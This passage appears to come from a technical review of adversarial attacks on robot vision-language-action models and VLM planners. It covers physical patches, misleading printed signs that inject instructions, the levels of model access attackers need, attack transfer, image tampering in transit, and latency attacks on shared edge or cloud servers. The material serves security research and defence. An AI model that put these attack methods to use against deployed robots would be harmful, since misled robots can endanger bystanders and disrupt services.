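The two columns also count failures differently. The researchers tested the real arm only on tasks it could do without a patch, such as putting a carrot on a plate, so the 43% includes only failures that appeared once the patch was there. The simulated rates include tasks that the robot would have failed anyway. In simulation, merely having a square of random coloured noise in view raised failures by only about 5 points. The real-arm test had no such control, so some of the 43% might come from the distraction or from ordinary variation between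 attempts.

The paper's results for a "physical" setting, which also reach 100%, come from simulated runs. Wang and colleagues call the setting "physical" because they computed the patch on data from real robots. Only the 43% result comes from a real arm.

Larger patches caused more failures. In one simulated test, the failure rate rose from 72% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 94% with one covering 10%. The trend is more reliable than the exact rates, because the paper reports two failure rates, 69% and 89%, for what appears to be the same 5% patch.

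Some patches came to look like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model, trained on a narrow range of robots and camera views, had learned to rely on the arm's appearance, so a false joint could mislead it about where the arm was. This hypothesis fits the account of a distorted representation.

A separate group, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), object in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that the earlier method lets the attacker use images from the whole run, including moments that have not happened yet. Their attacker sees only the first part of the run and must then leave one fixed patch in place. In simulated runs with limits of 220 to 520 steps, patches learned from 40 steps caused 72% to 90% of runs to fail, compared with 46% to 62% for the earlier methods under the same restriction. The earlier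 methods also had a much shorter computation than in the original study, so losing access to later images may not explain the whole drop from their original results. The more limited attacker still needs information from inside the model.

The evidence that patches work against a VLM decision module is much weaker than the evidence for signs. The only direct comparison here is Burbano and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.6 in the landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the attacker's success rate from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning made the model harder to mislead. But they tried only one kind of patch on one model, and a better patch might succeed more often.

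### What physical delivery costs the attacker

Distance makes a sign smaller in the image. For a simple camera, a letter of height $h$ at distance $d$ has a height in pixels of

$$s = \frac{f h}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. Suppose the delivery robot's camera has $f = 1000$. A letter 10 centimetres tall then covers 20 pixels at 5 metres and only 5 pixels at 20 metres, too few to make it out reliably. If the software shrinks the image before the model sees it, the letter shrinks too. Angle costs the attacker in a similar way: a sign that the camera sees from 60 degrees to the side appears half as wide.

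Blur depends on both movement and light, because a camera needs a longer exposure in the dark. If the robot turns at one radian (about 57 degrees) per second, an exposure of a fiftieth of a second smears the picture by about 20 pixels, the full height of a 10 cm letter seen from 5 metres. In bright sun, an exposure of a thousandth of a second smears it by one pixel. So the same sign might work at noon and fail at dusk. An adversarial patch also depends on particular colours, which a printer and a street lamp both change.

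The three studies tested these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | CHAI signs | PI3D objects | Patches on OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and angle | Varied drone positions in simulation; moved signs and vehicles in real photographs | Two virtual routes; free camera movement in real scenes | Rotation and skew while computing the patch; fixed camera on the real arm |
| Blur | Simulated camera shake | Artificial motion blur; about 56% success | Digital blurring, tested as a defence |
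| Light and weather | Good and poor light in real photographs; artificial rain, 63% to 80% success | Artificial brightness and contrast changes | No separate result |
| Bystanders | Signs in other languages, tested on the models only | Twelve people rated how realistic the objects looked | No test |

Burbano and colleagues pool the different positions and lighting conditions into one success rate for each place they put the sign. Their results show that signs can work despite ordinary variation, but not how far away a sign can be before it stops working. In their real-world test, Li and Chen found outdoor scenes, where the delivery robot works, hardest on average, with 43% and 50% success. They suggest that uncontrolled light and more complex surroundings are the reason.

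Other objects can hide a sign or patch. In Li and Chen's virtual rooms, the sign is an object in the scene, so a chair could stand in front of it. A patch that researchers paste into a finished image always lies on top. Wang and colleagues also chose spots where the patch would not cover the robot or the objects it needed. This makes the test fair, because covering a needed object, such as a carrot, could make the robot fail whatever the patch showed. But it also gives the camera a clear view of the patch, which it may not have on a busy pavement.

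Bystanders can read a malicious sign, so they may notice the attack and take it down. Burbano and colleagues give examples in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English that changed the driving system's choice, but point out that people who know those languages can still read them. They also describe an attacker who uses a removable display and clears the message afterwards. The twelve people in Li and Chen's study gave the best placements an average of 4.6 on a seven-point scale of realism. They were judging whether an image looked real, so their ratings don't show whether a bystander would find the text on a physical sign odd enough to remove it.

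### Control of the scene and control of the image stream

Researchers use terms such as "visual attack" both for placing an object in view and for changing the pixels after the camera has recorded them. The second is a much stronger power. The difference is easy to see in a formula. If $C$ stands for the camera, the frame at time $t$ is

$$I_t = C(S_t, o, v_t, \ell_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the rest of the scene, $o$ is the attacker's object, $v_t$ is the robot's viewpoint and $\ell_t$ is the light. A camera-only attacker chooses $o$ and where to put it. The robot's movements and the weather decide much of the rest. An attacker inside the image stream, for example one who has tampered with the camera cable, can replace $I_t$ with any image at all, and with a different one at every step. They can delete a pedestrian, which no poster can do unless it physically blocks the view.

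Many experiments that claim to study the first attacker give their attacker a little of the second one's power. Burbano and colleagues rule out tampering with the camera's images in their threat model, but they produce most of their test images with

$$I'_t = (1 - m) \odot I_t + m \odot a$$

Here $a$ is the picture of the sign, $m$ marks the pixels it covers, and $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. Only one region changes, as with a real sign. But the sign appears in exactly the intended colours, with no shadow unless someone adds one. The simulated patch tests work the same way.

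Testing in simulation or on edited images seems to inflate the results of some attacks more than others. The patch caused failures in up to 100% of simulated runs but 43% of trials on a real arm. GPT-4o followed pasted signs in 82% of driving images and printed signs in 88% to 93% of photographs. The sign tests used different scenes and choices, so the comparison is loose. Still, a difference between the attacks is plausible, because text is designed to stay readable when printed or poorly lit, while a computed pattern may depend on fine detail that the camera loses.

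The two attackers also call for different defences. If the camera signed each frame cryptographically, the robot could detect images altered on the cable, but not a false diversion sign in the street, because the camera would sign an accurate picture of it.

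## How much must the attacker know about the model?

Attackers who can put a poster in front of a robot may know very different amounts about its model. One might have a full copy of the model, while another has only watched the robot drive past. This difference often matters little if the poster is a readable sign, because a model that can read street signs can read the attacker's sign too. It matters more if the poster is an adversarial patch, because most of the patch attacks compared here, including one that its inventors call model-agnostic, use at least some of the model's parameters.

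### From full access to none

An attacker who has the model's weights can work backwards through them to compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. One backward pass covers every pixel. Wang and colleagues' partial-observation study computes a patch of 42 by 42 pixels in three colours, or 5,292 values. An attacker who could only submit images and read scores would need more than 5,000 queries to measure the effect of each value separately, and would have to repeat them after every change to the patch. Better search methods need fewer queries, but still many.

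Some attackers have only the encoders, which turn images and text into embeddings. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a VLA as

$$A = f(\mathcal{E}_v(v), \mathcal{E}_t(t))$$

where $v$ is the image, $t$ is the instruction, $\mathcal{E}_v$ and $\mathcal{E}_t$ are the encoders, and $f$ is the large model that produces the action $A$. With copies of the encoders, an attacker can calculate exactly what a patch does to the numbers that $f$ receives, but has to guess how $f$ will respond.

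Output probabilities give an attacker less information than the model's weights do. Suppose the delivery robot's model gives "wait" a probability of 0.70, and a new version of the attacker's poster lowers it to 0.68. The robot still waits, but the attacker learns that the poster improved. An attacker who sees only the text of the answer reads "wait" both times and can't tell that the poster improved.

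An attacker on the pavement doesn't see the model's text output. If the robot stops, they may not be able to tell whether it stopped because of the poster or because the controller detected a pedestrian. Each attempt also requires another encounter with the robot. In their slowdown study, Han and colleagues give the attacker only this outside view of the robot's behaviour and timing.

An attacker may also know nothing about the victim model and prepare the whole attack on a substitute, hoping that the attack will transfer to the victim. If the substitute happens to share the victim's encoder, this attacker may be better off than one who has collected a thousand text answers from the victim.

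Surveys disagree about what white-box, grey-box and black-box mean. Gong and colleagues count an attacker who can read intermediate activations as grey-box, but Liu and colleagues list internal representations under white-box access. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* uses "no-box" as another name for black-box, although only an attacker with query access can test attacks on the target model beforehand.

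### What a count of labels can show

Gong and colleagues give the studies in their review one of four access labels: white-box, which for them can include access to the training pipeline, grey-box, black-box, or "none", for a study that doesn't need to assume any access to the system. For the 25 security risks that they place in the model itself, the labels are:

| Type of risk | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box | None |
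|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model compromise | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Semantic manipulation | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Visual manipulation | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Misalignment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

How much the attacker must know depends mostly on how the attack works. Model compromise means poisoning the training data or altering the model, so researchers nearly always assume the attacker has access to the training process. Semantic manipulation uses misleading words, which usually requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Requirements for visual manipulation vary. Three attacks that compute a patch or an object's surface pattern are labelled white-box, and two patch attacks described as transferable in their papers' titles are labelled black-box. CHAI and PI3D, which use readable signs, are labelled "none".

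The label "None" covers different situations. In the two misalignment entries, robots learn the wrong goal without any attacker. CHAI's attacker queries the target model while preparing the sign, so "black-box" seems a better label. "None" fits PI3D better than CHAI, because PI3D uses a different model to help choose the sign's position.

The count also misses EDPA, an attack proposed in Xu and colleagues' paper. The paper proposes a defence too, and the review lists it only as a white-box defence. The review does include grey-box attacks elsewhere, among attacks on networks and groups of robots, such as the interception attack on the vacuum robot.

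These numbers reflect what researchers tend to assume for each type of attack. They don't measure how often a real attacker would have that knowledge, and Gong and colleagues describe their collection as representative, not exhaustive. The numbers also don't measure how much an attack weakens when the attacker knows less. Gong and colleagues rate the efficacy of all 11 white-box attacks and 8 of the 10 black-box attacks as high, but they judge each attack in its own paper's setting and warn against comparing the ratings as if they were scores.

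Limited knowledge of the model also constrains defenders. Of the seven security defences at the model layer, six require white-box access and one requires grey-box access. A robot maker that rents a closed model over the internet has neither, so it would need the model provider's help to use any of them.

### White-box and black-box attacks on one model

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests white-box and black-box attacks on the same model, a fine-tuned OpenVLA. Its test suite, VLA-Fool, uses LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with five trials per task. The black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which can be actions, trajectories or scores.

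| What the attacker changes | Knowledge | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, using gradients (five methods) | White-box | 40% to 79% |
| The instruction, by adding text (three methods) | Black-box | 41% to 82% |
| The image, with a patch that imitates an object | White-box | 75% |
| The image, with a patch on the robot arm | White-box | 100% |
| The image, with noise (six kinds) | Black-box | 48% to 85% |

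Full knowledge of the model gave no clear advantage in attacks on instructions. The best black-box method, which added meaningless text, did slightly better than the best method that used gradients. Four of the five gradient methods also had to keep the sentence grammatical, which probably made them less effective. Gradients may help more in attacks on images, where the arm patch caused every run to fail. But the patch that imitated an object did less damage than the most harmful kind of noise.

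Yan and colleagues list no failure rate for unaltered inputs in their results table, so the table doesn't show how much of the failure rate is due to the attacks. They also stopped each run after 200 steps, fewer than the partial-observation study allowed on the same four groups of tasks, so some runs may have failed only because they ran out of steps.

The black-box attacks require little knowledge of the model but a lot of access to the robot's inputs. Adding noise across the whole image requires the ability to alter the image stream, and adding text to the instruction requires control over what the robot is told to do, so a stranger on the pavement couldn't use either attack on the delivery robot.

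Yan and colleagues also changed the image and the instruction together to break the match between the two embeddings. These attacks caused average failure rates of 96% to 100%. The results table doesn't label the level of access they require, but the method has to compute the model's embeddings, so the attacker needs access to at least the encoders.

### Attacks that use part of the model

Xu and colleagues call EDPA model-agnostic because the attacker doesn't need to know the victim model's architecture or which robot it controls. However, they list the encoder's parameters as a requirement. The two patch attacks they compare it with, both from the earlier study of OpenVLA, also require the language model's parameters.

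EDPA doesn't need those because it doesn't use the robot's actions. Using sample images and their accompanying instructions, it disrupts the match between image and text and pushes the image's embeddings away from what they would be without the patch. Xu and colleagues define the encoder to include the step that converts image embeddings into a form the language model can use. Developers often train that step for one particular VLM, so an attacker who downloads only a general-purpose vision encoder may be missing part of what EDPA needs.

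Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attack VLM decision modules in *AdvEDM*, so their work is closer to the delivery robot than the tests on VLAs are. They assume that the developer has fine-tuned the language model on private data but left a public encoder, such as CLIP, unchanged. The attacker has a copy of that encoder and can alter only the image.

Earlier attacks with the same knowledge distorted the whole scene. *AdvEDM* explains that the model's description then no longer fitted the task in the system prompt, its reasoning broke off, and the system returned something like an error report. AdvEDM makes the model miss one object, or detect one that isn't there, and is designed to leave the rest of the scene intact. In image descriptions by five VLMs, removing an object succeeded 76.8% of the time, with a preservation rate of 66.7% for the rest of the scene. An older attack succeeded 85.2%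 of the time but had a preservation rate of only 11.3%. In decision tasks, AdvEDM succeeded more than 70% of the time for driving and 64% for robot manipulation.

An attacker who only wants to stop the delivery robot may not need this precision, since an error report leaves the parser with no action to pass on. AdvEDM also requires more access than putting up a poster. Its changes can affect any pixel, so the attacker has to alter the image after the camera has taken it. AdvEDM keeps the total change small so that people won't notice it.

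The partial-observation study describes its attacker as grey-box, meaning the attacker can query the model and use whatever internal information the patch computation requires, but cannot change the model. The method decides where to put the patch using the model's attention maps, which show what parts of the image the model links to each word. It then uses gradients to compute the pattern, and it needs the robot's actions and positions from the start of the run. Computing gradients normally requires the parameters, so this attacker would be white-box by Gong and colleagues' definition.

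After watching 10 steps, the attacker made 33% to 83% of simulated runs fail, depending on the group of tasks. After 30 steps, the range was 73% to 91%. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. The attacker could not compute, print and mount a patch between two steps of the same run, so in practice they would need a robot that repeats its task.

The attacker does not seem to need to know exactly how the robot prepares its images. Compressing each image before it reached the model lowered the average failure rate only from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring lowered it to 80.2%.

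Wang and colleagues also printed an 18-centimetre patch and tested it on a real arm, with 50 trials per condition. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The 43% failure rate in the earlier test on a real arm may therefore understate what a printed patch can do. However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because the patch faced a fixed overhead camera. As in the earlier test, the reported results include no harmless patch as a control.

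### Why attacks transfer

An attack can transfer when two models make similar mistakes. Models trained on similar images and text often represent them in similar ways, so a pattern that misleads one has some chance of misleading the other. Readable signs can transfer simply because both models have learned to read the same language.

A shared encoder makes transfer more likely. If the victim uses exactly the encoder $\mathcal{E}_v$ that the attacker has downloaded, a patched image $v'$ produces the same embeddings $\mathcal{E}_v(v')$ in both systems. The attacker can then test how a patch changes the embeddings without contacting the robot. The attacker still doesn't know how $f$ will respond, but $f$ was trained on embeddings of ordinary images and may well handle distorted ones badly.

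Fine-tuning makes the attacker's copy less accurate only if it changes the parts that the attack targets. AdvEDM targets the encoder, so a developer who retrains only the language model leaves the attacker with an accurate copy of the part the attack needs. Xu and colleagues propose retraining the encoder so that a patched image gives nearly the same embeddings as a clean one. In their tests, this made OpenVLA more resistant to EDPA and to older patches. But the training also keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the original ones, so the public encoder could still be a useful substitute for an attacker looking for new weaknesses.

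Many robot models are built from public parts. Gong and colleagues count eight of 17 representative systems as public, meaning others can reuse their code, weights, data or benchmarks. OpenVLA, for example, builds on the Prismatic-7B model, and another VLA, π0, builds on PaliGemma. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* associates white-box attacks with malicious insiders and full leaks. But if a robot runs on a lightly modified public model, an attacker can get much of the same knowledge by downloading that model. They would first have to identify it, perhaps from a licence notice or a conference talk.

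The measurements in these studies are weaker evidence of transfer than the argument might suggest. The partial-observation attack also worked on Hume, a second VLA, where it made 82% to 86% of runs fail after 30 steps. But the researchers appear to have computed new patches for Hume, so the result shows that the method works on another architecture, not whether a patch made for OpenVLA would work there. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adversarial instructions computed on one model also worked on others. Li and Chen's sign positions also carried over between VLMs. None of these results gives a success rate for a computed patch against a VLM planner whose internals the attacker has never seen.

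### Do hidden prompts protect a robot?

Keeping the prompts secret makes some attacks harder. CHAI's attacker knows the system prompt when preparing a sign, and both EDPA and the partial-observation attack use the instruction given to the robot to compute their patches. An attacker who doesn't know which actions the delivery robot can choose from will find it harder to make the robot pick a particular one.

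However, AdvEDM's calculation doesn't use the system prompt. To remove an object, it needs the image, the encoder and the object's name. Even if the developer hides the system prompt, a rule in it about stopping for pedestrians won't help if the model doesn't perceive the pedestrian. The noise in VLA-Fool doesn't require knowledge of the instruction either.

An attacker can also guess much of the prompt by watching the robot. Anyone who follows the delivery robot for an afternoon can see that it chooses when to wait, when to cross and which way to go around an obstacle. A poster that works with many plausible prompts has a good chance of working with the real one.

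This evidence is indirect because the attacks differ in many ways besides whether they use the prompt. A direct test would run the same attack twice against the same robot, once with the prompt known to the attacker and once with it hidden. Until then, a developer can reasonably expect a secret prompt to hinder an attacker who wants one specific action, but would be unwise to rely on it against an attacker who just wants the robot to fail.

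### Labels and actual requirements

The label for CHAI in this table is the one Gong and colleagues assigned. The others come from the studies themselves.

| Study | Stated label | What the attacker needs | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: patches | White-box | Architecture, weights and gradients | None; simulated arm |
| Yan and colleagues: noise | Black-box | No knowledge of the model; control of the image stream | None; simulated arm |
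| Yan and colleagues: added text | Black-box | No knowledge of the model; control of the instruction | None; simulated arm |
| Xu and colleagues: EDPA | Model-agnostic | Encoder parameters, sample images and instructions | Results from a simulated arm |
| *AdvEDM* | Grey-box | A copy of the encoder; control of the image's pixels | Real-world demonstrations on the project's website |
| Wang and colleagues: partial observation | Grey-box | Attention maps, gradients, the instruction and the first steps of a run | Printed patch; success on a real arm fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% |
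| Burbano and colleagues: CHAI | None | Queries to the target model and its system prompt | Printed signs, photographed with a robot's camera |

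## How does it matter whether the model runs on the robot, at the edge or in the cloud?

The model's location determines who can alter an image after the camera has taken it, whose computers the robot depends on, and how many other robots a delay affects. It doesn't change what a stranger can do with printed material, because the camera stays on the robot. The comparison below uses the invented delivery robot with the same VLM and prompts, running the model first on the robot's own computer, then on a nearby edge server, then in a provider's cloud.

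| | On the robot | On an edge server | In the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly exposed | Model weights on a device that someone can steal; a small computer and battery that long answers can tie up and drain | The wireless link; a host that several programs and robots share | Images that leave the operator's control; the internet connection; the provider's queues and tools |
| Removed | Image upload; the need for a connection at every decision | Weights on the robot; most of the computing load on its battery | Weights on any machine the operator has to guard |
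| Who controls the model | The robot's maker or owner | The site's administrator, or a mobile network company | The provider |
| When it fails | One robot gets no decisions | Every robot on that server gets none | Every customer the fault reaches gets none, perhaps in many cities |

Whether the model runs on the robot, at the edge or in the cloud, an attacker can still put up a sign, steal an operator's password or send false commands to the motors. Hardware inserted behind the camera also works in all three cases, because the camera has to pass its pixels to a computer on the robot before any server receives them.

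### Where makers run their models

Google offers both cloud and on-robot models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLM, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans tasks lasting several minutes and directs a separate VLA that moves the robot. Developers can use ER 2 through Google AI Studio, the company's online service. A second VLA, On-Device 2, runs on the robot for uses that can't tolerate network delay or have no internet connection. A developer could therefore run the planning in the cloud and the motor control on the robot. An outage would then stop new plans but not necessarily movement.

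Running the model on the robot is a recent option. According to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind introduces on-device Gemini AI model for robots* (2025), the first On-Device model appeared in June 2025 and was meant for two-armed robots. ETCentric's *Google Gemini Robotics On-Device Controls Robots Locally* reported Google's claim that the model performed almost as well as its cloud-based one. The comparison is Google's own and doesn't show how a local model would perform on a busy pavement.

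How a company distributes a model also affects what attackers can learn. Anyone with access to AI Studio can send ER 2 an image and read the answer, so an attacker could test signs on it without a robot, much as CHAI's attacker did with GPT-4o. On-Device 2 is harder to test because Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* lists it as available only to trusted testers, although those testers have the model's weights on their robots.

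### On the robot

A robot's onboard computer has to be light and use little power, so it takes longer than a server to make each decision. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) timed four VLAs on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, a robot computer limited to 70 watts, and on two server processors reached over Wi-Fi 7. The onboard computer took up to about three times as long, even though the server times included network delay. They also cite earlier work in which running the model on board shortened a robot's operating time by up to 45%. If the model runs on board, an attack that lengthens its answers would therefore drain the battery as well as delay the robot.

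A smaller model isn't reliably faster. On two onboard computers, *VLA-HWBench* (2026) found that parameter count explained at most 15% of the variation in response time between models. Response time instead followed the number of rounds a model needed to generate its action. A VLM that writes text needs one round per token, so even a small model can be slow if it writes a lot.

Some developers keep only a small part of the work on board. In *VLA-ULAP* (2026), a local predictor with 7.4 million parameters fills in between calls to a large remote VLA. The predictor takes 20.7 milliseconds per prediction on a small Jetson, compared with 289.3 milliseconds for one large VLA on a workstation processor. In simulation, the combination made about half as many remote calls as the large model alone and completed more tasks. Fewer calls give an attacker on the network fewer opportunities, but they don't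 protect the robot from objects or images placed in front of its cameras, because the local predictor uses the same cameras as the large model.

Model theft is a greater risk when the model runs on the robot. A delivery robot is often unattended in public, and a thief who opens it may be able to copy the model. Encrypting the storage helps, but the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the hardware must also protect the keys and memory. A thief who copies the weights has white-box knowledge and can compute adversarial patches offline. If every robot in the fleet runs the same weights, one theft exposes them all, and cancelling the stolen robot's passwords doesn't remove the thief's copy. The loss is smaller if the model is a lightly modified public one.

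A robot that runs its model locally may also still send telemetry, receive updates and accept commands over a network. Researchers have found serious flaws in commercial robots, such as the Unitree G1's critical vulnerabilities and the Reachy Mini Lite's unprotected prompt settings, that have nothing to do with where the model runs. Gong and colleagues also cite a malicious version of a package for SROS2, the security tools for ROS 2, that would reach a robot through its software supply chain. The same review cites RoboPAIR's success on two other commercial robots, the Clearpath Jackal and the Unitree Go2. RoboPAIR works through the robot's instructions, a route that remains open wherever the model runs.

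### On an edge server

An edge server spares the robot's battery and lets many robots share expensive processors. Adamopoulos and colleagues built a system that ran eight vision-language-action models on a server with four processors and served up to 64 robots while meeting 98% of its response deadlines. With 16 robots per processor, a single fault can stop a large part of a factory. The team lists jerky stop-and-go movement, unsafe navigation and halted assembly lines as effects of late answers.

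The VLAs on their server generate actions in a fixed number of steps, typically 5 to 10, so an image can't make one robot's request delay the others for long, the way it could on a server for a VLM that writes text.

Sharing a host also makes a break-in more damaging. In the edge-and-cloud design that Nagaraja and colleagues analyze, all the server's programs run on one host and are administered together. An intruder who takes over that host could rewrite the prompts, the session memory and the motor commands. To do the same to a fleet with onboard models, an intruder would have to break into each robot or into the system that updates them.

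A factory can put its edge server in a locked room and have its own staff look after it. A delivery company can't cover a city with Wi-Fi, so its robots would probably use the mobile network. *Wireless Edge-Assisted Adaptive Latent Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action Models in Physical AI* (2026) describes edge computing inside that network, for example in mobile switching offices. A server there is still close to the robot, but a telephone company controls the building and possibly the server itself.

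The wireless link is the other new weakness. An attacker who jams the radio signal can cut the robot off without reading or altering any data. Weaker interference may also matter if the robot uses connection quality to decide where to run computations. *EcoVLA* (2026), for example, divides a VLA's work between a robot computer and an edge server, and its scheduler responds to changes in bandwidth. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on another system of this general kind, in which weak radio interference distorted the offloading software's measurements of signal quality and steered tasks to a server the attacker had chosen. No one appears to have tried this on EcoVLA, but a developer who adds such a scheduler should assume that an attacker can influence its measurements of the link.

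### In the cloud

If the model runs in the cloud, someone who steals the robot doesn't get the model's weights. The operator can also use faster hardware than a robot could carry, and the provider can fix a weakness for all its customers at once.

Running the model in the cloud takes the robot's pictures out of the operator's control. A delivery robot photographs faces, number plates and front doors all day, and how long the provider keeps those images depends on its contract and its security. Someone who breaks into the provider, or into the operator's account with it, might see images from many streets at once.

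The provider also controls what the model can do while producing an answer. If the model can call outside tools, a poisoned reply from one of them can influence the robot's plan without passing through the operator's software, as in the attack chain that Nagaraja and colleagues describe. A robot that only has to choose among a few actions doesn't need web search, so its developer can leave such tools off where the provider allows it.

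Model updates are harder to avoid. A provider can replace or retire a model on its own schedule, and the robot may then react differently to the same street. A sign that failed to mislead the old version might mislead the new one, particularly if Burbano and colleagues are right that better text recognition makes a model more vulnerable to such signs. An operator can ask for a fixed version and repeat the security tests before each change, but the provider usually decides when to retire the old version.

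The operator also cannot control outages. A robot on the pavement stops receiving decisions whether the fault is with the provider, the mobile network or something in between, and the operator may not be able to tell which.

### Can someone alter the images on their way to the model?

In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers can alter a robot's images at three points. A supplier could hide malicious circuitry in the camera, someone could tamper with the memory that stores the images, and someone on the network could change the images during upload. They consider the upload the most severe threat because robots often send images to a cloud server over public Wi-Fi, and they write that attackers can "easily" change these images.

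This is true of an unprotected connection but not of a properly protected one. TLS, the protocol that secures websites, encrypts the data and also authenticates it. In simplified form, the robot sends each encrypted message $c$ together with a tag

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(c)$$

where $\mathrm{MAC}$ is a function that computes a short code from the message, and $k$ is a secret key that only the robot and the server hold. The server computes the tag again and rejects the message if the two differ. An attacker on the Wi-Fi can change $c$, but without $k$ cannot compute a tag to match. Encryption alone would not be enough, because some ciphers let an attacker flip chosen bits of a message without being able to read it.

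The robot must also check that it is talking to the right server. If its software skips that check, an attacker can pose as the server, decrypt the images, change them and pass them on over a second connection. Even with the check, someone on the Wi-Fi can still block or delay the images, or see when the robot sends them and how large they are.

TLS does not protect the other two points. If malicious hardware has already altered the image, the robot encrypts and authenticates the altered version, and the server accepts it.

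| Where the alteration happens | Does an authenticated connection detect it? | Does an onboard model prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the camera | No | No |
| In the robot's memory | No | No |
| During upload | Yes, if the robot checks the server's identity and the keys stay secret | Yes, because there is no upload |

Huang and colleagues tested what altered images can do once they reach the model. Their experiments don't involve intercepting a connection, and they don't discuss encryption. They had full knowledge of their targets, ACT and Baku, which are robot policies with 10 to 100 million parameters. To count as successful, an attack had to make the robot break a safety rule, rather than just fail at its task. Bringing a knife too close to someone, for example, broke a rule based on an international standard for robots that work near people.

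Across nine simulated tasks, the reported success rates average 52% for the most serious violations, 67% for the middle category and 50% for the least serious. But the rates listed for individual tasks average about 72%, 52% and 50%, so it is unclear which of the first two categories has the higher rate. By either set of figures, the robot broke the rules in roughly half of the attempts or more.

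In one scenario, an attacker with access to the image stream could alter about one frame in three and do as well as by altering every frame. Knowledge of the target model mattered more. When Huang and colleagues prepared the attack on a substitute model, its success rate against ACT fell from 50% to 10%.

For the physical test, the researchers altered recorded sequences and replayed them on a real robot arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed a knife towards a nearby person and approached them. This shows that altered images can lead to dangerous movements, but not that an attacker could compute the changes and insert them while the robot is working. The policies tested are also small enough to run on board, so a robot that used them would have little reason to upload its images.

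### When robots share a queue

A shared server lets an attack on one user slow down the others. The clearest measurements come from *GateDrain*, in which Gu and colleagues studied image classification on a standard set of small photographs. A small model on a Jetson answered when it was confident, and a larger model on a cloud processor handled the rest. The study did not involve robots, but they can divide their work in the same way.

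The system measures confidence as the gap between the small model's two most probable answers:

$$m = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

The image goes to the cloud if $m$, the gap between the small model's two highest probabilities, is below 0.72. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the gap is 0.85 and the Jetson answers. With 0.60 and 0.30, the gap is 0.30 and the image goes to the cloud. An attacker can therefore create work for the cloud by making the small model less certain, even if its preferred answer stays the same.

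Gu and colleagues did this by changing each pixel slightly. The share of images that went to the cloud rose from 46.3% to 99.9%. Attackers who knew less had less effect, but still a considerable one:

| How the attacker prepares the images | Sent to the cloud before | Sent to the cloud after |
|---|---|---|
| With full knowledge of the small model | 46.3% | 99.9% |
| On a substitute model | 46.3% | 69.4% |
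| By observing only whether an image goes to the cloud, at most 31 times per image | 46.3% | 88.5% |
| With one pattern, computed in advance and reused on every image | 45.9% | 78.8% |

The effect on other users depends on how busy the cloud server already is. Suppose that users send $\Lambda$ images per second in total, that attackers send a fraction $\varphi$ of them, and that the cloud receives a share $q_b$ of the ordinary images and $q_a$ of the attackers'. The cloud's load is then

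$$\lambda_c = \Lambda\left[(1-\varphi)\,q_b + \varphi\,q_a\right]$$

In the main simulation, users sent 50 images per second and the cloud server could process about 36.5. With no attack, the server received 23 images per second, or 63% of its capacity. When attackers sent half of the images and all of theirs went to the cloud, the total stayed at 50 per second, but the server's load rose to 36.5 per second, its full capacity.

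Queues grow much faster than load as a server approaches its limit. For a simple queue with random arrivals and unlimited room, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{\mu(1-\rho)}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of requests the server can process per second and $\rho$ is the fraction of its capacity in use. At 63% of capacity the wait is about 47 milliseconds, and at 93% it is about 364. The load has grown by half and the wait almost eightfold.

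Gu and colleagues simulated a queue with limited room, using processing times measured on real hardware. The attack raised the 99th-percentile response time for other users' cloud requests from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, a factor of 10.46. With other arrival patterns, the factor ranged from 2.26 to 12.8, mostly because some patterns caused long waits even without an attack. The effect would be much smaller on a server with plenty of spare capacity.

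The simulation left out network delay. The researchers also altered image files rather than objects in front of a camera, so a printed pattern might not produce the same uncertainty. But almost half of the unaltered photographs went to the cloud anyway, so an attacker who can choose which images to submit doesn't need to alter any. An odd arrangement of ordinary objects on a pavement might be enough to confuse a small model, though this is a guess.

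Their defence works better against some attackers than others. It limits how much cloud work each account can request and serves users who have proved their identity first. This kept 99% of those users' cloud responses within about 77 milliseconds during an attack. But it assumes that the attacker sends images from an unverified account. A camera-only attacker has no account, and the extra requests would come from the company's own robots, which the server trusts. Gu and colleagues exclude floods of requests from trusted users. The limit on each account would still apply, and a robot that reached it would have to rely on its small model's answer.

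Even without such a division of work, a text-writing VLM can burden a shared server with one long answer. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on the number and size of requests often miss this kind of attack, since a single request of ordinary size can cause heavy computation. In the earlier example, a 40-token answer took 1.1 seconds and an 800-token answer took 16.3. If ten delivery robots share a server that handles one request at a time, a sign that triggers the long answer from one robot can make the other nine wait up to 16 seconds, even if they are on different streets and never see the sign. A server that works on several requests at once would reduce the wait. One long answer would barely affect a large cloud provider, but a company whose robots all produce long answers might use up its quota.

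### The same sign in all three placements

Han and colleagues define a camera-only attacker, who has the same access whether the model runs on the robot, on an edge server or in the cloud. This attacker doesn't need network access, even if the robot depends on a network.

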